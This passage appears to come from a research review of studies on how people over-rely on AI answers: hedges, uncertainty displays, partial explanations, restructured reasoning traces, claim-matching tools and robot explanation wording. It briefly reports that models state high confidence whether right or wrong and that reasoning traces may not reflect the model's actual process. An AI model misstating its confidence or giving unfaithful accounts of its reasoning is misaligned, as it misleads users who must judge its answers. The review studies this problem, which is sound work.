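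Random hedging would look worse with a more accurate system. If the search engine were right 90 per cent of the time and people behaved the same way, an impersonal hedge would reduce their accuracy on the answers it appeared in from about 89 to 80 per cent.

When the system said "I'm not sure", people relied on it less, and they rated it no more human-like than without hedges (3.00 out of 5, compared with 3.07). The phrase uses the first person to report a state of mind, which critics of mental language object to, but their concern fits "I'm sure" better.

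### Showing where the uncertainty lies

A medical answer may combine well-known facts with a doubtful one, but a single hedge applies to the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people, using a similar set of medical questions and a model that was again right half the time. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram of scored arguments for and against it, and some saw the answer with uncertain words in red. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy.

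Marking low-probability words in red increased overall agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. Agreement with right answers rose from 83 to 89 per cent, and agreement with wrong ones from 52 to 57 per cent. People may have assumed that the unmarked words had been checked. Low word probability is also a poor sign that a fact is doubtful, since a model may split its probability between "often" and "usually" but give a wrong dose a high probability.

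The diagram resembles the two-sided explanations that seemed to help people judge exam answers, but people who saw it still accepted 52 per cent of wrong answers. They also opened links on fewer questions (32 per cent, down from 56) and searched the web on fewer (25 per cent, down from 34). One person explained not checking by saying, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge reliability from the diagram itself, which would be reasonable if its scores were accurate.

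A model's hedges often don't match its actual uncertainty. The researchers didn't select answers for the quality of the uncertainty scores, and they note that current methods tend to be overconfident even when the model is wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier work in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent whether their explanations were good or bad, and other work in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than admit doubt. It also describes a training method that made hedges match a model's uncertainty more closely. Better hedges therefore depend on changing the model or measuring its uncertainty some other way, and an instruction to "express uncertainty where appropriate" probably won't be enough.

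### Making people do some of the work

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to stop people from accepting an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca et al. (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

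A partial explanation gives some of the reasoning and leaves the user to finish it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People followed fewer incorrect suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and the fewest with full explanations.

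That result gives little support to forcing. If leaving out part of an explanation made people think harder, the benefit didn't make up for the lost information. Both tasks have answers that a person can check, and the result fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier. Leaving out part of the explanation makes checking harder. It might still help where a full explanation is so persuasive that nobody checks it, but tasks involving paths and spellings can't test that well. The comparison also covers only incorrect suggestions, so the half of the two-by-two table for correct suggestions remains empty.

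### Rearranging the reasoning

Long reasoning traces are tiring to read, and several groups have tried to make them easier to inspect. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write its solutions to school maths problems as self-contained steps. Each step includes its goal, premises and result, and a reader can click on it to see which earlier steps it depends on. Eighty people judged four solutions, two right and two wrong, either in this format or as ordinary reasoning text.

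| | Restructured steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, from 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who spotted at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

People found the new format significantly more useful and easier to use, but they were not significantly more accurate at judging solutions. The result in the last row is more worrying, though the groups are small enough that it could also be due to chance. Schröppel suspects the cause was the length of the new solutions, which were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because every step repeated its context.

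Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had more success with problems from the same collection. They kept the reasoning the same but presented it with colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem beside the solution, and buttons for stepping through it. Among 125 people, accuracy at checking the solutions rose from 73.5 per cent with plain text to between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent with the new layouts, and people were slightly faster.

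These layouts seem to make errors easier to find, but 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained a planted error, so a layout that made readers suspicious of everything would also score well. The study therefore mostly shows how readers handle wrong advice and provides hardly any evidence about how they handle correct advice. Testing the layouts for a system that is usually right would require a collection of mostly correct solutions.

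*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) deals with much longer text. It used one language model to divide another's trace into labelled phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and to summarise each one. Readers see the phases as blocks or on a timeline and can open them to read the original words. Eighteen people each tried both layouts and the raw text. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the layouts, and found at least one layout less work than the raw text. But they were about equally good at judging whether the model's answer was correct, with 17 of 18 right using the raw text, 17 using the blocks and 16 using the timeline.

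Nearly everyone was already right, so the test could not show an improvement. It does show that understanding a trace is different from judging an answer. Felder and colleagues also don't claim that the trace matches the model's internal process, so a reader could clearly understand an explanation that is unfaithful to that process.

### Less trust, same behaviour

Checking the evidence for an answer might reduce misplaced trust more than studying the model's reasoning. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) breaks both a language model's answer about scientific papers and the papers themselves into separate claims, then matches them. The reader can see which of the answer's claims have support, which have none, and what the answer left out. In the study, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this display and once with ordinary citations.

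The researchers in the study trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail, but they didn't rely on it less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how many characters participants changed in the model's text. They think participants kept the text because checking it was hard and time was short. Participants also found the display cluttered.

The measure can't show whether anyone relied on the model wrongly, because leaving a correct sentence alone is good editing, and rewriting it raises the count without improving the text. To fill in the two-by-two table, the experimenters would have to count the unsupported claims people removed and the sound ones they kept. With 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

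### What to write today

When a hospital robot leaves for its charger, defenders of mentalistic explanations would recommend that it display its belief, the source of that belief and its goal: "I believe the charger is in ward 3, because last night's map shows it there, and I want to charge before the ten o'clock delivery." People rate explanations that combine a belief and a goal as more useful than explanations that give only one. Researchers have not tested whether "I believe" and "I want" help people predict the robot's behaviour any better than the same facts stated without those phrases.

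Critics of mental language would explain a robot's destination by writing, "Last night's map shows the charger in ward 3. The battery is at 18 per cent, so the navigation program has set ward 3 as the destination." They would also avoid verbs such as "considers" and keep the robot from presenting itself as a companion. Experiments support part of this advice, since mental verbs and companion language both led people to attribute more of a mind to a system. But there is little evidence that plainer wording improves reliance. A five-minute video about how language models work made people warier of contradictory answers without making them more accurate, and a ban on first-person mental language would rule out "I'm not sure", which did better overall than its impersonal equivalent.

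Researchers who think it matters most that users can check what the AI says would care less about the verb. Their version might be "Going to charge in ward 3. Charger last seen there at 21:40; tap to see the map", with a warning only when the map is likely to be out of date. Their advice has been tested most directly. Highlighted routes reduced over-reliance when the mazes were hard, and when Kim and colleagues added sources to a chatbot's answers, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A nurse can check the charger's location in the same way, but she can't check the robot's fall warnings, and neither experiment tested advice of that kind.
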